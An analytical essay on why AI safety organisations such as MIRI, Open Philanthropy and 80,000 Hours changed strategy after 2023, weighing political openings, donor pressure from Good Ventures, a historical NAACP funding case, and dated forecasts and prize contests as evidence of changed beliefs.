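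Those shares understate the change, because much of the remaining "research" is also about policy. In its tax filing for 2024, MIRI (2025) describes research on technical questions relevant to regulation. In the same year, a member of its communications staff told Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI was doing much less alignment research than before.

However, the accounts are a poor guide to when the strategy changed. Research spending rose by 42% in 2023, the year of the change, and was still more than five times outreach spending. An article in TIME costs very little and hiring a new team takes a year or more, so anyone dating the change from the accounts alone would put it in 2024 or 2025, after the most favourable political conditions had passed.

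The Future of Life Institute's spending on its own programmes changed even less, from $5.1 million in 2022 to $5.4 million in 2023, although its open letter was one of the most prominent acts of advocacy that year. The institute already campaigned on AI and did not need to change its strategy, so the political opening mainly gave it a larger audience for about the same money.

A political opening should also lead organisations with very different risk estimates to change strategy at about the same time. Open Philanthropy first took up AI safety because it saw a low probability of a very large outcome, whereas MIRI's leaders thought catastrophe very likely. In early 2024, both cited the new politics among their reasons for changing strategy.

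Shared evidence about AI could also have moved the organisations together, but it should have moved them by different amounts. Suppose a new model is three times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Someone who starts with a risk estimate of 10% should raise it to 25%, while someone who starts at 95% should raise it only to about 98%. If new risk estimates drove the strategy changes, the most pessimistic organisations should have changed least, but MIRI, which was among them, abandoned its main line of work.

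This favours the political explanation, but a small change in estimated risk could still explain a change of strategy. For the person who put the risk at 95%, the chance of survival has fallen from 5% to 1.7%, a drop of about two-thirds. If all their options are unlikely to work, that drop might reasonably lead them to choose a different one.

### What happened when politics turned

If the political opening fully explained the organisations' political activity, that activity should shrink when the opening closes. This can be tested in the United States, where the opening closed in 2025. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, his first day back in office. In February, Vice-President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

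MIRI's outreach spending rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million that year, so the prediction failed. This is fairly strong evidence that MIRI was not simply following the mood in Washington, but its spending could have risen anyway for several reasons.

One is that MIRI had already committed itself by December 2024, when it was hiring and preparing a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. Advertising spending rose from $250 in 2024 to about $350,000 in 2025, and spending on outreach contractors rose by almost $890,000. Together these account for about 60% of the increase in outreach spending. If most of that was for the book, a large part of the increase came from a single project that MIRI had planned before Trump took office.

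The window may also have closed only partly. A new administration changes politics, one of Kingdon's three processes, but people can go on worrying about a problem whoever is president. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI reported that its conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier, and that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. An organisation asking for money has an incentive to report progress, but the claim is consistent with MIRI's decision to keep spending.

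MIRI also had no better plan to return to. In January 2024 it had called its policy efforts very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. An organisation with that view needs a political opening to start campaigning, but might continue after the opening narrows. MIRI had also replaced many researchers with communications staff, which is hard to reverse. Its continued campaigning in 2025 is therefore not evidence that it had revised its risk estimate.

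A year earlier, in 2024, MIRI's outreach spending rose by 85%, but it was less visible than in 2023, just as political interest in AI safety was cooling. Someone counting its articles and interviews would have made the opposite mistake and thought the prediction confirmed. The communications employee who replied to Roko attributed much of the quiet to the work of changing direction, and said more effort was going into long projects that MIRI had not yet announced.

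The growth of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025 fits the prediction better, although Berger attributed it to better research prospects.

In 2026 politics became more favourable again, at least in part. On 30 April Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). Sanders complained there that the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat, so the opening was still narrow. In June Anthropic publicly supported making it possible to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced models, so that society and alignment research could catch up. MIRI responded by asking its supporters to press their representatives for an international halt.

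MIRI also started a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that people who come for those subjects will become more willing to consider its long-term warnings. The wider range of topics is a different way to reach people, though a reader who saw only the topics might think MIRI had become less certain that extinction was the main danger.

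It will be hard to tell how much of MIRI's growth in 2026 comes from the new political opening. In December 2025, before any of these events, MIRI already expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, and possibly more than $10 million, so growth within that range needs no new explanation. Money is also a more plausible alternative explanation than it was in 2023. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its first fundraiser since 2019 raised $3.4 million, a little over half its goal, and that further large donations in 2026 will allow bolder plans. If MIRI spends well over $10 million, both the donations and the politics could be responsible.

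### ChatGPT as evidence about AI

A good objection to treating the political opening and belief revision as rival explanations is that ChatGPT was itself evidence about AI. Someone who moved into policy in 2023 may have been responding properly to both the evidence and the opening.

Specialists learned much less from ChatGPT than the public did, because it was a more convenient version of language models they could already use. They learned more from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In its own explanation, MIRI similarly says that ChatGPT changed the public conversation, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 surprised some of its staff.

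The objection weakens the test based on the mix of work, because a shorter timeline can also favour policy over research. If a research programme needs fifteen years and AGI now seems ten years away, the programme has probably lost most of its value, while a halt to AI development would give researchers more time. MIRI had complained in 2020 that its research was too slow for the time available. GPT-4 could have made that complaint more pressing in 2023, in which case some of the move from research to outreach would reflect a revised timeline. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll that autumn, and their median estimate was nine years until AGI, but only a matching poll from before ChatGPT could show how much the new models had changed their estimates.

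People who saw the evidence before the politics changed would be a better test. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and let some outside specialists try it months before its release. If those specialists' organisations started moving towards policy that autumn, when few politicians were interested, their beliefs about AI were the more likely cause. If they waited until the spring of 2023, the political opening probably mattered more. However, an organisation may take six months to act on what its staff have learned, and confidentiality agreements could have kept early testers from explaining a sudden change of plan to colleagues.

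Some of Berger's colleagues had already thought such breakthroughs highly probable, so they had little reason to revise their timelines when the models arrived. If they still put more money into policy in 2023, the political opening explains that better than a change in their timelines does.

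## What major donors want

MIRI had enough savings to turn to campaigning in 2023 without asking a donor's permission. Many other AI safety groups depend heavily on Good Ventures, and a donor's wishes can change what such a group does without changing its view of AI.

A policy institute's main donor may dislike campaigns to halt AI development. The donor can tell the institute to stop campaigning, or offer money only for other work. It can instead fund institutes that never wanted to campaign and leave the rest to shrink. It may not have to do anything, because an institute that fears losing its grant may guess what the donor dislikes and avoid it. The donor can also persuade the institute that such campaigns are a bad idea.

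A donor can influence a recipient's strategy through instruction, selection, anticipation or persuasion, but only persuasion changes what the recipient believes. If the field dropped its campaigns, an outsider would find it hard to tell which of these had led to the change.

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organisations tend to meet the demands of whoever controls the resources they need, an idea known as resource dependence theory. Dependence is greatest when the resource is essential, its owner can freely decide who gets it, and few others can supply it. Moskovitz described his own position similarly in 2024. He thought his apparent power over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other donors for unusual causes, not from his board seat, which he offered to give up.

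### The Good Ventures exits

In March 2024 Open Philanthropy's Berger wrote that its donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, had become more involved, so some decisions that staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input. The exits came less than three months later.

In the announcement that Berger relayed, Good Ventures said it was withdrawing from areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and less than 10% of any one focus area. It did not close any whole programme, but by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. The foundation said it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It acknowledged that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

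The foundation did not list the areas. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration). Berger confirmed that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds and that Good Ventures would not pay for this work.

A shortage of money doesn't explain these exits. Good Ventures still planned to increase its giving, and the budget for farm animals was to stay the same, with the money for shrimp moving to other animals. In the forum discussion, Moskovitz explained that he had run short of energy, attention and political influence, which were more limited than capital and which each new area used up to some extent. He wrote that money had at one stage felt almost infinite, and that he and his colleagues had assumed everything else was too.

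Moskovitz gave three examples. He worried about retribution for his political work in an election year, but accepted that because he believed in the work. He had long thought about insect welfare but wasn't convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over. He had also discovered that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed.

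The earlier budget model leaves out costs like these, but they are easy to add. Suppose a donor values each hour of its leaders' attention at $100,000 of grants. The next table compares a small area with a large one, measuring good in units of what $1 million achieves at the donor's cost-effectiveness bar. An area is worth keeping if it produces more units than its total cost in millions of dollars.

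| | Small area | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grants | $5 million | $200 million |
| Good done | 12 units | 480 units |
| Leaders' attention | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Total cost, counting attention | $15 million | $300 million |

The donor drops the small area and keeps AI safety, even though AI safety takes ten times as much attention. Both do 2.4 times as much good per dollar as the bar requires. If an hour of attention were worth only $50,000, the small area would cost $10 million in total and the donor would keep it. The donor could therefore leave an area because its own leaders had become busier, without revising its opinion of the work.

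A change of belief about AI may still have played a part, since alarm about AI can make a donor busier. Moskovitz wrote that AI safety deserved more of the foundation's limited attention in this period, and that it already demanded more attention than he had. He didn't say that he had raised his risk estimate or shortened his timeline. FTX's collapse also contributed. While FTX was giving, he felt that the causes he supported were gaining more large donors, but after it collapsed he became preoccupied with the lack of them.

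Moskovitz's reasons went beyond time. He wrote that he had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust new ones by default, and that he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. He had first tried to remove individual grants, but couldn't predict when a grant was made whether he would come to regret it, so he preferred to "leave potential value on the table". This complicates the foundation's assurance about the value of the work. Moskovitz seems to have thought that most of it was worth someone doing, but he had more doubts about some of it than a grantee would gather from the announcement.

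### Was it a blacklist?

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought Good Ventures had misdescribed the change. Lightcone works on AI safety, partly through the discussion site LessWrong, but could no longer get Good Ventures money through Open Philanthropy. Habryka argued that if the foundation were only reducing its number of causes, a group working on its top cause should still have qualified. He called the policy a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions, and predicted that it would have a chilling effect on people who had not lost funding.

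Moskovitz agreed with part of this. He wrote that he felt responsible for every grantee but couldn't know them all, so he had needed to cut broadly. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong, even if supporting it did good on balance. He also accepted, based on Habryka's account of people in the field, that his decisions had "empirically a chilling effect", which he had not intended and would try to reduce.

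Habryka had lost funding, and has since said he thinks Open Philanthropy does harm overall, even apart from the limits its donor sets. Both are reasons to give less weight to his judgement of how much damage the exits did. But the two men differed less about the facts of the policy than the word "blacklist" suggests, and the donor's admission is better evidence of a chilling effect than a former grantee's complaint.

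Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed more about motive. Habryka suspected that talk of limited capacity was partly a polite way to describe worries about reputation. Moskovitz at first said this was basically right, adding that the harm fell on the wider movement as well as on him. He feared, for example, that research on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on their makers. When readers concluded that he cared only about publicity, he withdrew his agreement and said "PR risk" was too narrow a description.

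One commenter pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press had concerned areas that Good Ventures was continuing to fund. Journalists had attacked work on AI risk and the influence of billionaires, and had mostly ignored shrimp and digital minds. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Habryka's suspicion, that the foundation was dropping whatever had already embarrassed it, because AI risk should then have been among the first areas it dropped.

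It is much weaker evidence that reputation didn't matter. Moskovitz said he had looked for areas where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high, so he could keep a heavily criticised area if he strongly believed in it, as the donor in the table does. He was also thinking about future trouble, and small areas may have escaped criticism only because few journalists had noticed them. He had learned from experience that a minor grant can cause lasting annoyance. In 2019 Good Ventures funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, in unrelated work. Many people in the city came to see Moskovitz as a Boudin supporter, although he hadn't voted for him.

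Habryka later put his case more strongly in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast interview. He claimed that a project had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Moskovitz to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response. A listener, quoting the forum discussion, objected that reducing everything to reputation ignored Moskovitz's sense of responsibility for what he paid for. That objection seems fair, since a donor who feels responsible would want to leave some areas even if nobody found out who had funded them.

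### What people stop proposing

Berger warned in June 2024 that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant likely to use up Good Ventures' limited attention. Its staff would therefore have to predict which grants the donor would find troublesome, and applicants would have to guess what the staff would predict. The most doubtful proposals may disappear before anyone can refuse them.

AI policy work aimed at American conservatives is the best documented example. Around the end of 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, confirmed in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He wrote that the limits were fuzzy, and much looser than suggested by a rumour that Good Ventures avoided anything even slightly conservative. Good Ventures still funded plenty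 of work that involved talking to Republicans. His team also recommended right-of-center projects to other donors, and he reported that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 such donors.

Muehlhauser thought the limits should make little difference to what people did, because millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for this work and his team had found only a few projects it considered good enough after years of searching. Habryka replied that Good Ventures had almost never refused a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, whereas outside donors turned down most of what it sent them. A founder who wanted to work with the political right would therefore face a much greater risk of getting no funding.

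Both accounts could explain the shortage of good projects. Muehlhauser's would explain it if few people had good ideas for such work, and Habryka's if people with good ideas had gone elsewhere or never applied. Comparing the number of good applications before and after founders learned of the limits would help to decide between them. A consistently low number would favour Muehlhauser's account and a decline would favour Habryka's, although the Republican victory in November 2024 gave people a new reason to apply at about the same time.

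Some evidence suggests that recipients of this money speak freely on other subjects. In response to doubts about how often Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticised the leading AI companies, one of Muehlhauser's colleagues collected examples. The list shows that such criticism doesn't automatically end a grant. But two of the people on it worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and the list can't show how many others kept quiet. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy would work with its own critics, but thought that criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz was riskier.

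Some of the limits changed in October 2025, when Berger announced that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-term future, case by case. He gave no reason for the change. He did not think the change was huge in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors by then and could already seek money elsewhere.

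The donor's willingness to pay for digital minds research changed twice in 16 months, but there is no sign that the opinion of Open Philanthropy's staff changed. The staff had wanted to explore the subject before the exits, and Berger invited other donors to fund it on the day he announced them. The grants alone could therefore be misread as showing that Open Philanthropy lost interest in the subject in 2024 and regained it in 2025.

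Staff and donor may have been closer on some of the other areas. One anonymous commenter claimed that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also disliked those areas. If so, the exits partly reflected agreement between those leaders and the donor, and the foundation's statement that it alone had decided would be true but incomplete. Berger disputed the related claim that his staff had been told to drop the work instead of seeking other donors for it, and said they were looking for such donors.

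### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Historians can sometimes use private letters to learn whether a donor changed an organisation's strategy. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, used the papers of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and one of its donors. The NAACP spent its early years fighting lynching and mob violence against Black Americans. After 1930 it turned to the campaign against segregated schools that led to the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Francis argues that the NAACP's largest donor steered it towards education, a process she calls movement capture.

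The donor was the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund after Charles Garland, a young radical who had at first refused his inheritance. Garland told the fund's directors not to try to control the policy of any group they supported. Their first grant to the NAACP, in 1922, was $2,500 for publicity supporting a federal law against lynching. No foundation had supported the NAACP before, and no individual had given it as much as $1,000.

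James Weldon Johnson, a leader of the NAACP, was the fund's only Black director. In 1924 he gave his fellow directors five recommendations on how they could do most for civil rights, beginning with more work against lynching and ending with a fairer share of public money for Black schools. But the directors were losing patience with their grantees' ideas, and in May 1929 they stopped accepting applications and decided to design projects themselves. That October a committee of the fund proposed giving the NAACP about $300,000. Only $10,000 of this, the smallest item in the budget, was for work on lynching.

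The argument depends most on letters from March 1930, when the fund wanted a cheaper plan. Its treasurer, Morris Ernst, complained to Walter White of the NAACP that White was taking too long. White wrote privately to Johnson that the fund already had the costs it needed. Johnson suspected that Ernst had something unstated in mind, and advised White to find out what it was but to put forward the NAACP's own plans. White then asked Ernst exactly what he wanted and promised to supply it. When White sent the draft, he told Ernst that he had "no pride of authorship".

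Under the final plan, the NAACP would receive $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing. Ending lynching was no longer a goal. The fund's directors approved the plan by six votes to five.

Francis also read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often the board discussed violence, education, labour and voting. The board discussed violence most in every year up to 1931, and then discussion of education rose sharply. The minutes date the change well but can't show who wanted it, so she also needs the letters, especially the private ones between White and Johnson, who had no reason to flatter the donor when writing to each other.

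Other scholars, including Mark Tushnet, trace the education campaign to the NAACP itself. They cite a memorandum by White and a study of school funding by W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine. Francis replies that White drafted the memorandum to Ernst's specifications, that Du Bois was losing influence at the NAACP, and that the final grant excluded his magazine. Others explain the change as organisational maintenance, in which a group short of money adopts whatever aims will keep it going. Francis accepts that this explains part of the change, but thinks it ignores how little power Black leaders had when they bargained with white donors.

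The disagreement with Tushnet matters more for separating money from belief. In both Francis's account and the organisational maintenance account, the NAACP's leaders could still believe that violence was the most urgent problem while they worked on schools. If Tushnet is right, some of them had come to see schools as a priority for their own reasons.

The letters do not rule out his view. They are strong evidence that Ernst shaped the proposal and that White gave Ernst what he asked for. But in the passages Francis quotes, neither White nor Johnson explicitly objects to education, and Johnson sat on the committee that drew up the fund's plans. The final narrowing to schools also came later, after the Depression had reduced the fund's assets and the grant had shrunk to $10,000. In 1934 the NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided that this was too little to fight on more than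 one issue.

Historians took White's memorandum as proof of what the NAACP wanted, although the Garland Fund had asked for it and helped to shape it. Good Ventures withdrew from areas but, unlike the Garland Fund, did not ask grantees to adopt new aims. Even so, anyone who studies AI safety groups through their published plans could be misled in the same way by a grant proposal or strategy that a group wrote after talking to its main donor.

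### Telling pressure from agreement

Correspondence would be the best evidence for AI safety groups too, especially messages between colleagues from before a grant was settled. If an institute's staff had discussed dropping a programme for months before the donor mentioned it, they probably agreed with the donor. If the idea first appears in a note about what the donor might like, pressure is the better explanation. Drafts can also help, because a programme that was in the first draft but not in the one sent to the donor suggests that staff anticipated the donor's wishes. Most of this material is private, though the donor was willing to explain an unusual amount in the public argument over the Good Ventures exits.

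Refused grants are informative only if researchers can also count the grants that nobody proposed. Suppose Open Philanthropy's staff think 100 projects deserve money. If the donor agrees on all of them, the staff recommend 100 and the donor approves them all. If the staff expect the donor to object to 20, they may recommend only 80, and the donor approves all 80. The refusal rate is zero in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need the staff's ratings of the projects from before anyone considered the donor's reaction. Habryka similarly proposed asking the staff whether they could still make their most valuable grants. He expected them to say that they had lost a non-trivial share of these. Berger agreed with "non-trivial", but not with Habryka's description of the change as huge.

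The arrival of a second large donor can help show, without access to private documents, whether an institute agreed with its first donor or feared losing its money. Suppose an institute gets 80% of its money from Good Ventures and avoids policy work with conservatives. Another donor then offers enough to replace all of its funding and doesn't care whether it does such work. If the institute soon begins working with conservatives, and similar institutes without a new donor do not, it probably avoided that work for fear of losing money. If nothing changes, the institute more likely agreed with its old donor, although its staff may also lack the contacts to work with conservatives.

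This works only if the new donor is independent. People with fortunes in AI company shares have wishes of their own, so their money could replace one kind of pressure with another. Habryka also doubted that a donor who gave through Open Philanthropy would stop its staff worrying about Moskovitz's reputation. Moskovitz hoped that such a donor would, and said that as far as he knew he did not interfere with the other donors Open Philanthropy already worked with.

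Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, now directs large sums from other donors, so its recommendations to them can help show whether its staff agreed with Good Ventures' exits. Berger did not name wild animals or invertebrates among the areas that Good Ventures reopened that October. If staff now recommend work on these animals to other donors as readily as they once did to Good Ventures, they probably never stopped believing in it. If they rarely recommend it, even to interested donors, some of them may have agreed with the exits from the start.

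## Dated records of belief and organisations' stated reasons

A forecast that a group's staff wrote for their own use would reveal much more about their beliefs than a plan the group wrote for its donor a year later, which may reveal little. Few AI safety organisations have published such forecasts, so it matters how well weaker records can replace them.

A record of belief is most useful if it is a number, predates the strategy change and comes from someone with nothing to gain from the answer. A word like "plausible" can mean 10% or 50%, and someone can keep using it while their estimate moves from one to the other. Dates matter because people who have just made a decision tend to remember good reasons for it. Showing a change also requires two records that answer the same question. The very high risk estimates that MIRI's researchers gave before ChatGPT show that they were already pessimistic,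 but not whether they later became more so.

| Record, from most to least useful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| The same people's probabilities, collected privately before and after the change | Staff come and go, which can shift the average |
| A probability published in advance, with a prize or bet attached | It may be only one person's view |
| A forecast that staff publish for its own sake | They may soften it to suit their employer |
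| An earlier, smaller decision that fits a changed estimate | Something else may have caused it |
| A reason in the announcement of the change | The organisation chose it to persuade |
| A reason in an appeal for money | The organisation chose it to please donors |

Even the weaker records carry some information. Suppose an organisation would cite shorter timelines 90% of the time if they had caused its change of strategy, and 60% of the time if they had not, because the field is discussing them widely. An observer who starts out 50% confident that timelines were the cause should become 60% confident after reading an announcement that cites them.

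### Why later explanations are weak evidence

An organisation's leaders can be honest about their reasons and still be wrong about them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers picked the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

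Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause. In some experiments, people who only read a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. The head of an AI safety group who has to explain a turn towards AI will naturally think of shorter timelines, as an outsider would. If a new chief executive or a nervous donor was the deciding factor, the head of the group may not know it.

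Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that this asked too much of the participants, who could not have seen an effect that appears only across many people's choices. Choosing an organisation's strategy also differs from choosing stockings, because staff argue about it for months and write memos. They should know which arguments persuaded them, but they are less likely to know why the subject came up that year and not the year before. Their explanations are therefore a better guide to the direction of a change than to its timing.

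Organisations also give their reasons to an audience. For *Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control* (1984), Gerald Salancik and James Meindl studied 18 years of shareholder letters from 18 American companies. Managers of companies with erratic results were more willing than other managers to take both the blame for bad years and the credit for good ones. Salancik and Meindl concluded that these managers wanted to seem in control of events they did not control.

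Stated reasons still have some value as evidence. A reason deserves more weight if giving it harms the speaker's interests, if it is specific enough for later events to contradict it, or if it is embarrassing. Salancik and Meindl's finding is grounds for caution about embarrassing reasons, since admitting a mistake can make a leader look capable of learning. Berger may have had that motive when he admitted in 2026 that people with short timelines had predicted recent years much better than he had. But he also conceded that particular rivals had been right on a question that people can check, and a leader who only wanted to look wise could have found an easier way to do it.

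### Two attempts to put a price on changing a funder's mind

On 23 September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT came out, the FTX Future Fund offered large prizes to anyone who could change its view of AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) lists the probabilities the fund wanted people to challenge and how large a change would earn a prize.

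| Claim | Probability in September 2022 | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

The prize thresholds show how strong an argument had to be to win. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a claim by how likely the new evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. Moving from 15% to 35% triples the odds, and moving from 15% to 7% divides them by 2.3. Every $500,000 prize required evidence strong enough to shift the odds by a factor of two to four, and the $1.5 million prizes required a factor of about six to 17.

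The fund also thought these changes would significantly alter its approach. In the budget model, a fall in the risk estimate from 15% to 7% cuts the value of AI safety work by just over half. The funder in the earlier example, which gives $200 million of a field's $400 million, would then stop giving unless other donors cut back first. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that better answers could change how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, so they seem to have expected effects of roughly this kind.

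The 15% risk estimate applies only if AGI arrives by 2070, so the overall risk also depends on the timeline. Beckstead said he spread his probability of AGI's arrival over the century, giving a year now about twice as much weight as a year near 2100. That implies about a 42% chance of AGI by 2070, and so about a 6% chance of catastrophe from AGI developed by then. If he had decided that AGI by 2070 was twice as likely, the 6% would have doubled without any change in his view of how hard AGI is to control.

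The prize comes close to the ideal record because it gives dated probabilities and the amount offered for changing them. But a footnote explains that the probabilities were Beckstead's own, and not necessarily those of his team or its funders. The fund also judged whether it had changed its mind, and could save $1.5 million by deciding that it hadn't. To guard against this, it planned to have independent forecasters with strong track records review some entries, and to pay at least $200,000 if they thought it had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes.

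The fund's spending did not change, because its team resigned seven weeks later. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The surviving record shows one grantmaker's beliefs just before ChatGPT's release. If he answered the same three questions again, comparing his answers would give better evidence of whether his beliefs had changed than most strategy announcements do.

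Open Philanthropy (2023) took over the idea on a smaller scale, offering $225,000 for six essays on the same two subjects, the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. It set no thresholds. A panel of its staff gave two-thirds of the marks for changing a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying the concepts involved. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants could not tailor their essays to one person.

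The panel included staff from both the global health and the catastrophic-risk sides of the organisation. Before the contest, their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two figures at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%, which is wider than the gap between the Future Fund's thresholds. So two people in the same organisation could disagree by more than the shift in belief that the Future Fund thought would transform its own grantmaking. If authority passed from one panellist to another, the organisation might act on a very different estimate even though nobody had revised theirs.

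Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries. Most of the winning essays argued that AI was less dangerous or would arrive later. One of the two first-prize essays argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and a second-prize essay put the chance of deceptive AI arising by default below 1%. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which experienced forecasters rated the danger from AI far lower than specialists did. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

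Six months later Open Philanthropy announced its plan to double spending on catastrophic risks. If the essays changed the panel's views at all, they probably made it less concerned, yet planned spending rose. That doesn't show that the panel ignored them. The contest asked for novel considerations, and a funder already worried about AI would find more novelty in arguments against its view. Schukraft also cautioned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Doubling could still have made sense after a modest fall in risk estimates, since Berger had given several other reasons for it.

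Open Philanthropy announced the winners without giving the panel's new estimates. A second pair of ranges, even one as vague as the first, would have shown whether the 135 entries had any effect on its staff's views. The contest is better evidence that the funder wanted to hear objections than that it revised its beliefs.

### What forecasters came to expect

Timelines shortened across the wider field. The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers in mid-2022, and again in late 2023 after ChatGPT was released, when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Katja Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that the date by which respondents expected an even chance of this had moved from 2060 to 2047.

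Although the timeline changed, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The dates also depend heavily on wording. When researchers were asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date by which they gave it a 50% chance was 2116 in the 2023 survey, down from 2164 in 2022. Comparing the 2022 answer about tasks with the 2023 answer about occupations would wrongly suggest that researchers had come to expect automation much later.

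Metaculus, a public forecasting website, shows a larger shift. The first two figures below come from a reply by Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours to readers of its 2025 announcement. The other two are from the organisation's podcast host, Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

| Date of forecast | When Metaculus forecasters expected AGI |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | 2056 to 2058 |
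| March 2025 | 2030 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 |

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts in public every few months. In late 2025 it corrected an omission in its model and lengthened its timelines by one to two years. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports shorter timelines again. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

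These forecasts are strong evidence about the people who made them, because they are numerical, dated and repeated, and because the authors lengthened their timelines in 2025 even though *AI 2027* had made them famous for short ones. They are much weaker evidence about anyone else. If the staff of a research institute already believed in 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2035, the survey date's move from 2060 to 2047 brought other researchers closer to the institute's view and didn't require the institute to change it. A shift in the field makes it more likely that an organisation's timeline shortened, but the organisation's own records are needed to establish whether it did.

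### 80,000 Hours and "AGI by 2030"

80,000 Hours is a good case for this test because it gave a timeline as a reason, later changed the wording and discussed its decision at length with critics. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced the shift towards AGI on 20 March 2025 and wrote in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that AGI by 2030 was plausible. The website gave the same date until January 2026, when 80,000 Hours replaced it with "within the next decade". Someone who reads the page today without its footnote would think a ten-year forecast had justified the decision in 2025.

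The footnote adds that 80,000 Hours does not put most of its probability on AGI arriving before 2030, or on it arriving between 2030 and 2035. Its estimate for AGI by 2030 is therefore below 50%, but could be 40% or 5%. There is no figure for its earlier view either, only Bowerman's recollection that most of the staff had once expected AGI later.

Bowerman supported the 2030 date partly with the Metaculus forecast. A reader objected that the Metaculus question tests a few benchmarks and the assembly of a model car, which falls well short of replacing human workers. Bowerman agreed that it was a mediocre measure of AGI, and said he had included it mainly to show how far "we and others" had shifted. He was using the field's change of mind to illustrate the change among his own staff. Old forecasts by the staff would have been better evidence.

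80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service in 2023, after pausing it in January 2021. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) said one reason was that transformative AI seemed more likely to come soon, which favoured programmes that pay off quickly. This is some evidence that the organisation already had shorter timelines two years before its wider change of strategy. But the explanation dates from 2025, and by 2023 the organisation also knew of more candidates and more open jobs, which might have been reason enough to restart the service.

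80,000 Hours had also been discussing its change of strategy before the announcement. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, wrote in March 2025 that the discussion had been going on for more than a year, so it began in early 2024 or before. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which led many people to shorten their timelines that winter, came out in September 2024. Their release can't have prompted the discussion, though it may have contributed to the final decision.

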